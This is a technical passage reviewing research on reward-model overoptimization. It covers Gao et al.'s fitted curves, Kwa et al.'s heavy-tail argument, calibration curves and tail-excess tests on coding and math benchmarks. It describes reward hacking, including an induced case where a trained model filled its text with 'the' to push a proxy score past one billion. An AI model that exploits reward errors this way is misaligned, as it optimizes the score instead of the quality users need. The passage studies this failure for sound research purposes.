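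### Two questions about a given optimizer

Error is independent of quality if, among answers to the same prompt, it has the same distribution at every quality level. Whether this holds can depend on the scale used for the scores. The scale that matters for KL-penalized training is the one used in training, while any increasing scale can be used for best-of-n. If error is independent of quality on at least one such scale, best-of-n selection is guaranteed not to fall below the baseline.

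The other question is how cheaply the optimizer can reach extreme errors. Best-of-n reaches an output of base probability p when n is around 1/p, however high its score. The ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies the output's probability by e^(t/β) relative to typical outputs, where t is the gap between their scores. The output starts to dominate when

t > β · log(1/p).

At β = 1, an output with a base probability of one in a billion dominates if it scores more than about 21 points higher than typical outputs. This condition also applies to bounded scores and finite sets of outputs, which the formal definition of a heavy tail doesn't cover.

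Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average for the chat model Llama 2, which would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama 2 of 13.35 nats. By the condition above, the sequence would dominate the ideal policy only if β were below about 0.0014.

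## What overoptimization curves and measured tails show

Quality can rise and then fall under either explanation, so a fall alone doesn't show which is right. The shape of the fall and the tails of reward-model scores give more information. Kwa and colleagues based their argument for quality-dependent error on an earlier team's measurements of the fall and their own measurements of the tails.

### A reward model in place of human judges

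Tracking true quality throughout optimization would take a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences. The gold model's score plays the role of true quality V.

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. The gold model always labels a given pair the same way, so the proxies' error comes from their limited size and data, not from inconsistent annotators.

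The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations. The researchers optimized it against the proxies by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. An average gold score below zero therefore means that the outputs are worse than the base policy's.

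The gold model also makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it scored an answer about a pothole (0.55) above the usual answer, "A sponge" (0.48). With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected the sponge, best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 selected the pothole. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate an answer, the experiment doesn't measure their shared error.

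### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy. The researchers tried a version without this flaw, but it extrapolated worse.

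The best-of-n formula, chosen after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), also predicted well the results of later runs up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, but β was smaller for larger proxies, so the gold score took longer to fall.

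More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, four passes over them to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons to 0.655.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from better answers. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

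Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in gold score, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did, although the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

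None of these trends favours one explanation over the other. In the simulations with independent heavy-tailed error, a more accurate reward model also delayed the fall and made it smaller.

### How Gao and colleagues explained the fall

Gao and colleagues compared their results with a simple model of noise. If quality V and error X are independent and Gaussian, each extra point of score raises expected quality by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), so expected quality can't fall as the score rises. They proved that this also holds approximately for any error distribution confined to a narrow enough range.

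A more general formula shows what it would take for quality to fall. If quality is Gaussian with variance σ² and the error is independent with any distribution, expected quality changes with the score s at the rate

1 − Var(X | U = s) / σ².

Quality therefore falls only at scores where the error varies more among outputs with that score than quality varies among all outputs. This cannot happen with Gaussian error, or with error that never differs from its mean by more than the standard deviation of quality. It can happen with Student-t error, because some high-scoring outputs have unusually high quality and others have a huge error.

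The gold scores did fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or a different process was at work, and they favoured the second explanation. They interpreted the β term mostly as extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs beyond the range of the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. They attributed the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, or ordinary selection for noise.

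They did not test this interpretation by measuring the error. Independent heavy-tailed noise also has "some other distribution", so their argument did not rule it out.

They used the same split to estimate how much it would help to retrain the reward model on fresh data during reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across k rounds, retraining raises the final gold score by β·d·log k. It does not change the part of the error that they attributed to regressional Goodhart.

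### Whether quality fell below the baseline

In best-of-n, an average gold score below the baseline would rule out independent error, which can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues describe gold scores that rise and later decrease, but their text doesn't report a measured average below zero. They write that the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization, but this is a property of the fitted formula. A real policy has finitely many outputs, so its average gold score can't fall without limit.

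The best-of-n curve crosses zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. A run that ends at 10 nats therefore includes the crossing only if the peak comes before about 2.5 nats, or n = 32. In a run that ends at n = 1,000, the peak must come before about n = 11. The tornado answer's score of −0.34 is for one answer to one prompt, so it isn't evidence of a crossing.

The shape of the curve is also informative, but only well past the peak, because any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its maximum. Two of the earlier 0-or-1 examples, both with a baseline of 50%, show how much the shapes can differ. The last column gives the parabola in d that starts at the baseline and has the same peak as the example.

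| Example | n | Share of good answers | Parabola with the same peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom (peak at n = 11) | 100 | 66% | 65% |
| | 1,000 | 58% | 50% |
| | 100,000 | 52% | 12% |
| Gaussian error, 1.5 times as large for bad answers (peak at n = 5) | 64 | 50% | 51% |
| | 1,000 | 21% | 22% |

With independent heavy-tailed error, quality falls more slowly as it approaches the baseline, whereas with quality-dependent error it keeps falling past the baseline and, in this example, stays close to the parabola. In the earlier example of a trade-off between measured and unmeasured features, quality also eventually falls in proportion to log n, as it does in the fitted formula. Gao and colleagues note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who devised the model behind this example, found very similar curves in toy environments.

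The successful prediction at n = 60,000 therefore favours quality-dependent error. The strength of this evidence depends on how far past its peak the gold score was by then.

### Reading a tail from a sample

Kwa and colleagues used two standard tools to judge how heavy the tails of reward-model scores are.

A quantile–quantile plot, or Q–Q plot, compares a sample with a chosen distribution. Each point pairs a score with the value at the same rank in an ideal sample from that distribution. If the scores follow the distribution, apart from a shift or rescaling, the points lie on a straight line. If the scores have a heavier upper tail than the distribution, the points at the right end bend upwards.

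The difference between these tails is easy to see in large samples. One draw in 16,000 lies more than 3.8 standard deviations above the mean for a Gaussian distribution, 8.7 for an exponential, and about 15 for a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom.

The Hill estimator assumes that the tail follows a power law, with P(X > x) proportional to x^−a. It takes the k largest values in the sample and averages the logarithm of their ratio to the next largest:

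H = (1/k) · [log(x₁/x_{k+1}) + … + log(x_k/x_{k+1})].

For a power law, these logarithms average 1/a, so H estimates 1/a. A small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k includes values from the body of the distribution, where the power law no longer holds. Researchers therefore plot H against k and look for a range where H stays level.

| Distribution of 30,000 scores | Typical H, k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 3,000 |
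|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, starting at 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Gaussian, mean 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

A single value of H can't distinguish a heavy tail from a light one, because a light-tailed sample also gives 0.20 at some k. H also changes if we add a constant to every score, even though such a constant has no meaning for a reward model. We can't compare values of H computed from different quantities either. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for instance, applies the estimator to the gap between each score and a fixed maximum.

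### The tails of two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Reward model | Text | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Close to Gaussian |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Heavier-tailed than a Gaussian, possibly heavy-tailed |
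| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 2 7B-chat | Close to Gaussian, with a longer tail on the low side |

Starling's scores on random text could have a light or a heavy tail. The Q–Q plot against an exponential distribution was consistent with both, though one outlier was weak evidence for a heavy tail. The Hill estimate, computed from the k largest scores, was about 0.20 over one range of k and fluctuated elsewhere. A power-law tail with an exponent of 5 would give 0.20, but so would an exponential distribution in a sample of this size, at a k of about 470.

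The text written by Llama matters more, because a policy trained from a language model doesn't start by producing random tokens. For this text, the Hill estimate never levelled off and the exponential Q–Q plot bent downwards, which both suggest a light tail. The longer tail was among the low scores, which best-of-n doesn't select.

These samples contain few outputs much rarer than one in 16,000. The automated search for high-scoring token sequences, described earlier, went further into the tail but found only modest scores. Kwa and colleagues estimate that producing the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. That figure is correct if the base policy's average score was −0.33, but their formula uses +0.33, which gives 0.019.

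Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. If the scores are Gaussian, a policy could gain nearly five standard deviations at the same divergence by keeping only its highest-scoring outputs. Favoring the sequence takes so much divergence because the sequence is so improbable. Llama's log-probability for it averages about −10 per token, roughly what picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would give.

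### From light tails to dependence

Kwa and colleagues then argued as follows:

1. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, optimization eventually lowered quality.
2. Reward models appear to have light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors.
3. Light-tailed error that is independent of quality can't cause such a fall.
4. The error therefore probably depends on quality.

One possible objection is that they measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores can hide heavy-tailed errors. But this can't rescue the independent-error explanation. Let m be the median quality. If error and quality are independent, at least half of the outputs with an error above t also have quality of at least m, and so score above t + m. Therefore

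P(X > t) ≤ 2 · P(U > t + m).

If error and quality are independent, a light upper tail in the scores guarantees a light upper tail in the errors. Errors can have a heavy upper tail while scores have a light one only if error and quality are dependent, which is what Kwa and colleagues set out to show.

The third step is weaker. Their theorems describe the limit of very hard optimization, and quality can fall for a long time before it reaches that limit. Suppose that in the 0-or-1 example the error is independent of quality and Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 for 99% of outputs and 10 for the other 1%. This error is light-tailed, yet best-of-n selects a good answer about 85% of the time at n = 30 and only about 55% at n = 1,000. The share eventually returns to 100%, but only at impractically large n. To rule out a fall at any n, we need the stricter condition that Gui and colleagues identified,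 a log-concave error density, which this mixture doesn't have.

The Q–Q plots are some evidence against such a mixture. A sample of 16,000 would contain about 160 of the noisier outputs, which would bend the plot sharply. But if only one output in 100,000 were noisier, 85% of samples of that size would contain none, while best-of-60,000 sampling would draw at least one noisier output 45% of the time.

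The first two steps also concern different reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not. The proxy scores that Gao and colleagues recorded offer a way to check this, because the average proxy score under best-of-n is the average highest score among n outputs, and how fast it grows with n depends on the tail of the score distribution.

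| Distribution of scores | Average highest of 1,000, in standard deviations above the mean | Average highest of 60,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Exponential | 6.5 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 8 | 32 | 3.9 |

Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, which increases by a factor of 1.3 between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. The best-of-n curve bent slightly downwards. Gaussian or slightly lighter tails produce this shape, whereas power-law tails like the one in the table would have bent the curve steeply upwards. OpenAI's proxies therefore appear to have had light-tailed scores too, at least among outputs that best-of-60,000 can reach. If so, the inequality above implies that independent errors also had light tails over that range.

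The failure that Kwa and colleagues proved possible under heavy tails looks quite different. To produce it deliberately, they treated a reward model's score as true quality and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on the sum, which was the proxy score. The software adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. The model learned to write text crammed with "the", and its proxy score passed one billion. They noted that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

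Kwa and colleagues also acknowledged that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible token sequences, so a better search might find enormous scores. This matters little for best-of-n, because a sample of 60,000 outputs is very unlikely to contain text with a probability of e^−1340. Extreme scores on such text therefore can't explain why the gold score fell. The limitation matters more for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy step by step and can eventually reach text that the base policy would almost never write.

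The evidence is also limited because rescaling the scores can change both the tail of the error and its dependence on quality. The argument of Kwa and colleagues supports the claim that error depends on quality only when error is measured on the reward model's own scale. That scale is the right one for KL-penalized training. With best-of-n, though, a fall in quality that stops above the baseline could still come from error that is independent of quality on another scale.

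### Score tails in newer reward models

Yano and colleagues measured the shape of the score distribution more directly, using newer reward models and answers that they could mark as correct or incorrect. If quality has only these two levels, all answers in each group have the same quality, so the spread of scores among incorrect answers comes entirely from error.

They fitted nine kinds of distribution to the scores of Pythia 12B's answers to competition mathematics problems, then applied the Anderson–Darling test, which compares a sample with a fitted distribution and gives extra weight to the tails. The table shows the share of problems on which each distribution passed, for some of the reward models and groups of answers.

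| Reward model and answers | Gaussian | Student-t | Skewed Gaussian | Skewed Student-t | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, correct | 47% | 53% | 74% | 81% | 23% |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B, correct | 45% | 44% | 65% | 56% | 23% |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B, incorrect | 23% | 27% | 43% | 35% | 0% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B, incorrect | 20% | 21% | 55% | 52% | 1% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, incorrect | 45% | 48% | 67% | 63% | 3% |

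Replacing the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution barely improved the fit, but allowing skew improved it a great deal. With skew allowed, heavier tails helped only for RAMO. Laplace distributions, which have exponential tails, usually failed. These results agree with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in scores, and extend that finding to errors.

The published fits don't reach far into the tail. Judging from the fit statistics, each fit used only about 300 incorrect answers, even though the dataset has 10,000 answers per problem. A sample of 300 can reveal a very heavy tail, but it can't reliably separate a Gaussian from a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. In the synthetic simulations, that Student-t distribution was on the boundary between rising and falling quality at n = 512.

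Yano and colleagues also compared the upper tail of each group's scores with its lower tail. On Pythia 12B's answers, five of the six reward models produced a longer upper tail, relative to the lower tail, for incorrect answers than for correct ones. On Llama 3 8B's answers to grade-school math problems, five of the six produced a relatively longer upper tail for correct answers. The relation between error and quality can therefore change when the same reward models score another language model's answers to different problems.

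Kwa and colleagues proved what would happen if reward-model errors were heavy-tailed, but their measurements mostly pointed to light tails. Zhang and colleagues later cited that paper for the claim that heavy tails arise in reward-model scores. In their training experiments, both teams introduced the heavy tails themselves.

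## Tests that use labels of true quality

The tail of a score distribution shows how extreme the scores get, but not whether the outputs with extreme scores are good. To find that out, researchers need labels of true quality. They draw many outputs for each prompt from one base policy, score them with the reward model and label each one, for example by checking a math answer or running a program's unit tests.

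### The calibration curve

The next step is to rank the outputs for each prompt by score and average the labels at each rank over all prompts. This gives the calibration curve Q(u), the average quality of outputs that score higher than a share u of the base policy's outputs. The curve completely determines the result of best-of-n. Since the rank of the selected output has density n·u^(n−1),

average quality under best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

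Gui and colleagues call this the quantile identity and credit the approach to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They also derived the effect of one more draw:

gain from draw n + 1 = ∫₀¹ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra draw changes the selection only if it beats the current best. The factor u^n · (1 − u) is the probability that the current best ranks below u and the new draw ranks above u. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 32 to 33 draws depends mostly on whether the curve is rising or falling around the top 3% of scores.

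Gui and colleagues proved that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the calibration curve, Q. If Q never falls, drawing more samples never lowers expected true quality. If Q rises and then falls, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak.

As n increases, the quality of the answers that best-of-n selects can rise, fall and rise again. This contradicts a stronger theorem that Khalaf and colleagues state, that best-of-n has at most one peak or trough for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that answers are right if the reward model ranks them between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or above the 99.999th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then selects a right answer 10% of the time at n = 1, 95% at n = 50, 6% at n = 5,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000. A fall in quality therefore doesn't show that quality will stay low at larger n.

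With a pool of K labelled outputs per prompt, researchers can average over every subset of n outputs instead of drawing new outputs. The output with the jth-lowest score is the top scorer in a share C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One pool of 32 outputs gives the whole curve up to n = 32. At n = 8, 70% of the selections come from the four outputs with the highest scores.

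### What each explanation predicts

The tail excess is the average quality of the top-scored outputs minus the baseline. The four measurements are the calibration curve, the tail excess, and two comparisons of the error at different quality levels.

| Measurement | Independent, heavy-tailed error | Quality-dependent error | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve | Rises, then returns to the baseline | Can rise, level off, return to the baseline or fall below it | What happens at ranks too high for the pool to contain |
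| Tail excess | Positive, shrinking towards zero for smaller top shares | Can be positive, zero or negative | Which explanation is right, if it is not negative |
| Spread and tail of the error at each quality level | The same at every level | Different between levels | Whether the difference affects the highest scores |
| Log-survival plot of bad outputs' scores | Flattens as scores rise | Can have any shape | The tail beyond the sample, or whether good outputs have the same one |

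A negative tail excess is the most informative result because it rules out independent additive error. Under independent error, however heavy its tail, the average quality of the top-scored outputs can't fall below the baseline, because a better output needs a smaller error to reach any given score. A best-of-n average below the baseline rules out independent additive error for the same reason. Both results depend only on how the scores rank the outputs, so they also rule out independence after any increasing transformation of the scores. The calculation has to include every output above the score cutoff, because even under independence the outputs within a single band of scores can average below the baseline.

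A simpler version of the test compares pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. If the error is independent of quality, the right answer scores higher at least half the time. A reward model that scores the wrong answer higher in more than half of the pairs must therefore have error that depends on quality.

When labels are only right or wrong, no other pattern in the ranks for a prompt can rule out independence. Suppose that right answers pass every score threshold more often than wrong ones. If we plot the share of each group that passes against the threshold, the curve for right answers lies to the right of the curve for wrong answers, though the horizontal gap may vary. If both groups have continuous scores over the same range, we can stretch some parts of the score axis and compress others until the gap is one point everywhere. The scores of right answers then have the same distribution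 as the scores of wrong answers with one point added, so the error is independent of quality.

For the same reason, a return to the baseline doesn't prove that errors are heavy-tailed. The rare fault described earlier brings best-of-n back to the baseline if it affects good and bad answers equally, even when every error has a light tail. For example, errors without the fault could be Gaussian, and faulty scores could follow a Gaussian with mean 10 and the same spread. A faulty score's error also depends on quality, because a score of 10 is too high by 10 for a bad answer and by 9 for a good one.

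Comparing the spread of errors is more useful for KL-penalized training, where the scale of the scores matters. With right-or-wrong labels, researchers can compare the variance of scores among right answers with the variance among wrong answers to the same prompt, as Yano and colleagues did. A difference in variance is evidence that errors depend on quality when measured on that scale. But "wrong" may include both nearly correct answers and nonsense, so some of the spread among wrong answers may reflect real differences in quality.

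A log-survival plot shows, for each score s, the logarithm of the share of bad outputs that score above s. If all the bad outputs are equally bad, their scores differ only through error. The curve then falls ever more steeply if the error is Gaussian, is a straight line if it is exponential, and flattens if it follows a power law. Gui and colleagues recommend this plot for identifying the tail when error is independent. Adding a curve for good outputs helps test independence, because independent error would give the same curve shifted to the right. If the curves cross, bad outputs pass some thresholds more often than good ones, and error is not independent on any scale.

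The plot needs a lot of data because Laplace and Student-t errors differ clearly only at large values. A Laplace error with scale 1 exceeds 1, 2 and 3 in 18%, 6.8% and 2.5% of draws, and a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom does so in 20%, 7.0% and 2.9%. But the Laplace error exceeds 10 only about once in 44,000 draws, compared with about once in 900 for the Student-t error. Combining prompts gives more data, but if some prompts have noisier scores than others, the combined errors can look heavy-tailed even when each prompt's errors are Gaussian.

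### Withholding the question from the reward model

Gui and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. Four open reward models scored the answers, first with the question and then without it. Because the answers stayed the same, any change in the best-of-n curve came from a change in how the reward models ranked them.

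With the question included, no reward model showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy up to n = 256. Only Tulu-3 8B showed one when the question was left out. The accuracy of the answers it selected peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The interval accounts for the researchers choosing the peak after they saw the curve.

The answer-only condition removed the question but also changed the format, making the answer the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. To separate the two changes, Gui and colleagues ran two controls on two of the reward models. Both controls kept the normal chat format. One replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

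| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best n | Fall by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| | Answer only | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| | Placeholder question | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| | Wrong question | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and answer | 0.812 | +0.084 | 256 | none |
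| | Answer only | 0.799 | +0.101 | 256 | none |
| | Placeholder question | 0.792 | +0.089 | 256 | none |
| | Wrong question | 0.639 | +0.005 | 8 | 0.023 |

Rank accuracy is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The only statistically clear fall was Tulu's, when it scored answers without the question. Tulu did nearly as well with a placeholder as with the real question, so missing information alone can't explain the fall. The change of format is a plausible cause. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, removing the question caused no clear fall for any of the four reward models.

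The 95% interval for Tulu's answer-only tail excess runs from −0.048 to −0.013, which would rule out independent error if the correctness labels were taken at face value. However, the grading program marked an answer as correct only if it could extract a final answer and match it to the reference. The mark-up that normally surrounds a final answer was 2.6 percentage points less common among the top 1% of answers than among the rest, so some of the apparent fall in quality may come from missing formatting rather than wrong mathematics.

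### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used a public dataset from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 responses. The tasks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, Python programming and following instructions. Programs such as unit tests and answer checkers labelled each response as right or wrong.

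Frick and colleagues generally kept only prompts for which between 10% and 90% of the responses were right. This filter doesn't affect the test for independence, because independent error makes each right response at least as likely as a wrong one to rank in the top four, however many right responses the prompt has.

Gui and colleagues evaluated 13 learned reward models on the five tasks, which gives 65 combinations of model and task. They measured tail excess as the accuracy of the top four responses minus the accuracy of all 32. Tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

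| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Fall from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |

Best-of-1 is a random choice, so when n = 1 gives the best result, the last column shows how far best-of-32 falls below a random choice. With Starling, best-of-32 chose a working program 16.5 percentage points less often than a random choice would have. With Eurus, whose rank accuracy is 0.537, best-of-2 can beat a random choice by only about 2 points, so the 5.9-point fall from best-of-2 leaves best-of-32 roughly 4 points below a random choice.

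Gui and colleagues interpret these results as a weakness in code generation, and don't use them to test whether error is independent of quality. But independent error can't cause results below the baseline, so we can infer that these reward models' errors depend on quality, at least on some prompts. The evidence is clear for Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, whose losses also appeared on held-out prompts. It is weaker for the other three. With about 500 prompts, chance would typically move the tail excess by about 0.01, so −0.014 for Eurus is not convincing on its own.

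Splitting the results by language model strengthens the case for Eurus. Its tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. With about 127 prompts for each language model, −0.127 is much further below zero than chance would normally put it, even allowing for the choice of the worst group. The overall figure was close to zero because the two groups nearly cancelled out. The sign also varied between language models for the other five reward models with negative tail excess.

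Four of the six reward models ranked wrong programs above right ones more than half the time, so quality fell from the first extra draw, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call "immediate decline". The errors' dependence on quality here involves more than a wider spread of scores for bad outputs, since reward models with that flaw can still rank most pairs correctly. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear case of the rise and fall that started the dispute, with quality peaking at n = 2.

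The other 59 combinations had no negative tail excess, which is compatible with either explanation. They also involve only mild optimization, since best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, compared with about 10 in the longest best-of-n runs by Gao and colleagues.

### Starling's scores on chat text and code

Kwa and colleagues had also examined the Starling model in this test, Starling-RM-7B-alpha. They found that its scores on chat text were close to Gaussian, but they had no quality labels to test whether its error depended on quality.

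The programming results confirm that Starling's error can depend on quality, whatever the tails of that error are. They don't show that its errors on code have light tails, because Kwa and colleagues studied short texts that began with five random tokens, not programs. They also don't show that dependence caused the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with different reward models, and Starling's selections on MBPP+ never improved. On the other four tasks, Starling's tail excess was not negative, so independent error remains possible there.

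### Predicting failures with and without labels

Gui and colleagues also tested whether tail excess can predict where limiting n will help. For each combination, they split the prompts into two halves, chose a limit on n using one half and tested it on the other. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total. The limit clearly improved accuracy in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on the science task.

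They compared three predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen case where the limit helped above a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Needs quality labels | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

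Tail excess was not clearly better than rank accuracy, because the reward models that failed at the top of the ranking were also poor at ranking ordinary pairs. These two problems need not occur together. In the earlier simulations with noisier scores for bad outputs, quality fell even when rank accuracy was 83%. Unlike rank accuracy, tail excess also shows which values of n are at risk.

The spread of the highest scores predicted nothing useful. The shape of the score distribution alone can't determine whether best-of-n will select right or wrong answers. Suppose that half the answers to a prompt have Gaussian scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. As n grows, best-of-n eventually selects only answers from the second half. The overall distribution of scores is the same whether those answers are right and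 the rest wrong, or the reverse.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a similar limit for any number of reward models. For any function h of the response that averages zero for the prompt, the scores would be the same if true quality were V + h instead of V and every reward model's error were X − h instead of X. Agreement among reward models therefore can't rule out an error they all share. Detecting such an error requires outside information about quality or further assumptions.

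### Errors in the labels

Unit tests sometimes reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones. Let a be the share of correct programs that pass and b the share of incorrect programs that fail. If neither share depends on the score, the measured tail excess is (a + b − 1) times the true excess. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.95, it is 85% of the true excess. These errors shrink the measured excess but don't change its sign, as long as the tests are better than guessing (a + b > 1).

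Mistakes that depend on the style of the response are more serious. On MBPP+, the failing programs with the highest reward scores were about 13% longer than other failing programs and more likely to be valid Python. They also had text outside the code block 13 percentage points more often. If the testing software mishandled such text, it would reject working programs that reward models tend to score highly. This would fully explain Starling's result only if the software rejected working programs more often among the top four responses, by enough to lower their measured accuracy by at least 16 points. Someone could check this by reading a sample of high-scoring failures.

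For open-ended tasks, researchers often use a stronger judge model's ratings in place of true quality. Suppose the judge's rating is V + η, where η is random noise with variance τ². The measured error of a reward model is then X − η. Since every reward model's measured error contains the same −η, the judge's noise looks like an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab showed that this noise adds τ² to the variance of each measured error and to the covariance between any two.

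In a simulation, the average error of four reward models had a true variance of 0.625. Judge noise with a variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Measuring the error once against each of two judges with independent noise, then taking the covariance of the two measurements, gave 0.623, close to the true value.

The judge's noise, η, can also make independent error look quality-dependent. When η is high, the measured quality is too high and the measured error too low, which adds −τ² to their covariance. For example, suppose quality, the error and the judge's noise are independent, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The measured error and measured quality then have a correlation of −0.32, although the true correlation is zero. Using one judge to measure the error and another to measure quality removes this bias if the two judges' noise is independent.

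Real judges may not meet that condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges built on different language models. The judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If one judge served as the reward model and the other supplied the labels of true quality, higher-scoring responses to open-ended prompts would tend to have lower measured quality, even if neither judge was reliable.

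Tail excess is less sensitive to judge noise than the measured error is, because noise unrelated to the scores averages out among the top-scored outputs, as it does in the baseline. But if the judge and the reward model overrate the same outputs, the tail excess will be too high. A positive tail excess is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is safe to optimize when the judge is closely related to it.

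### Outputs that the pool doesn't contain

A pool of 32 or 256 outputs per prompt shows little about outputs that the base policy produces once in a million attempts. Best-of-n rarely selects such outputs unless n is very large, but reinforcement learning can make them common. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, a policy could put all its probability on outputs that the base policy produces once in 485 million attempts.

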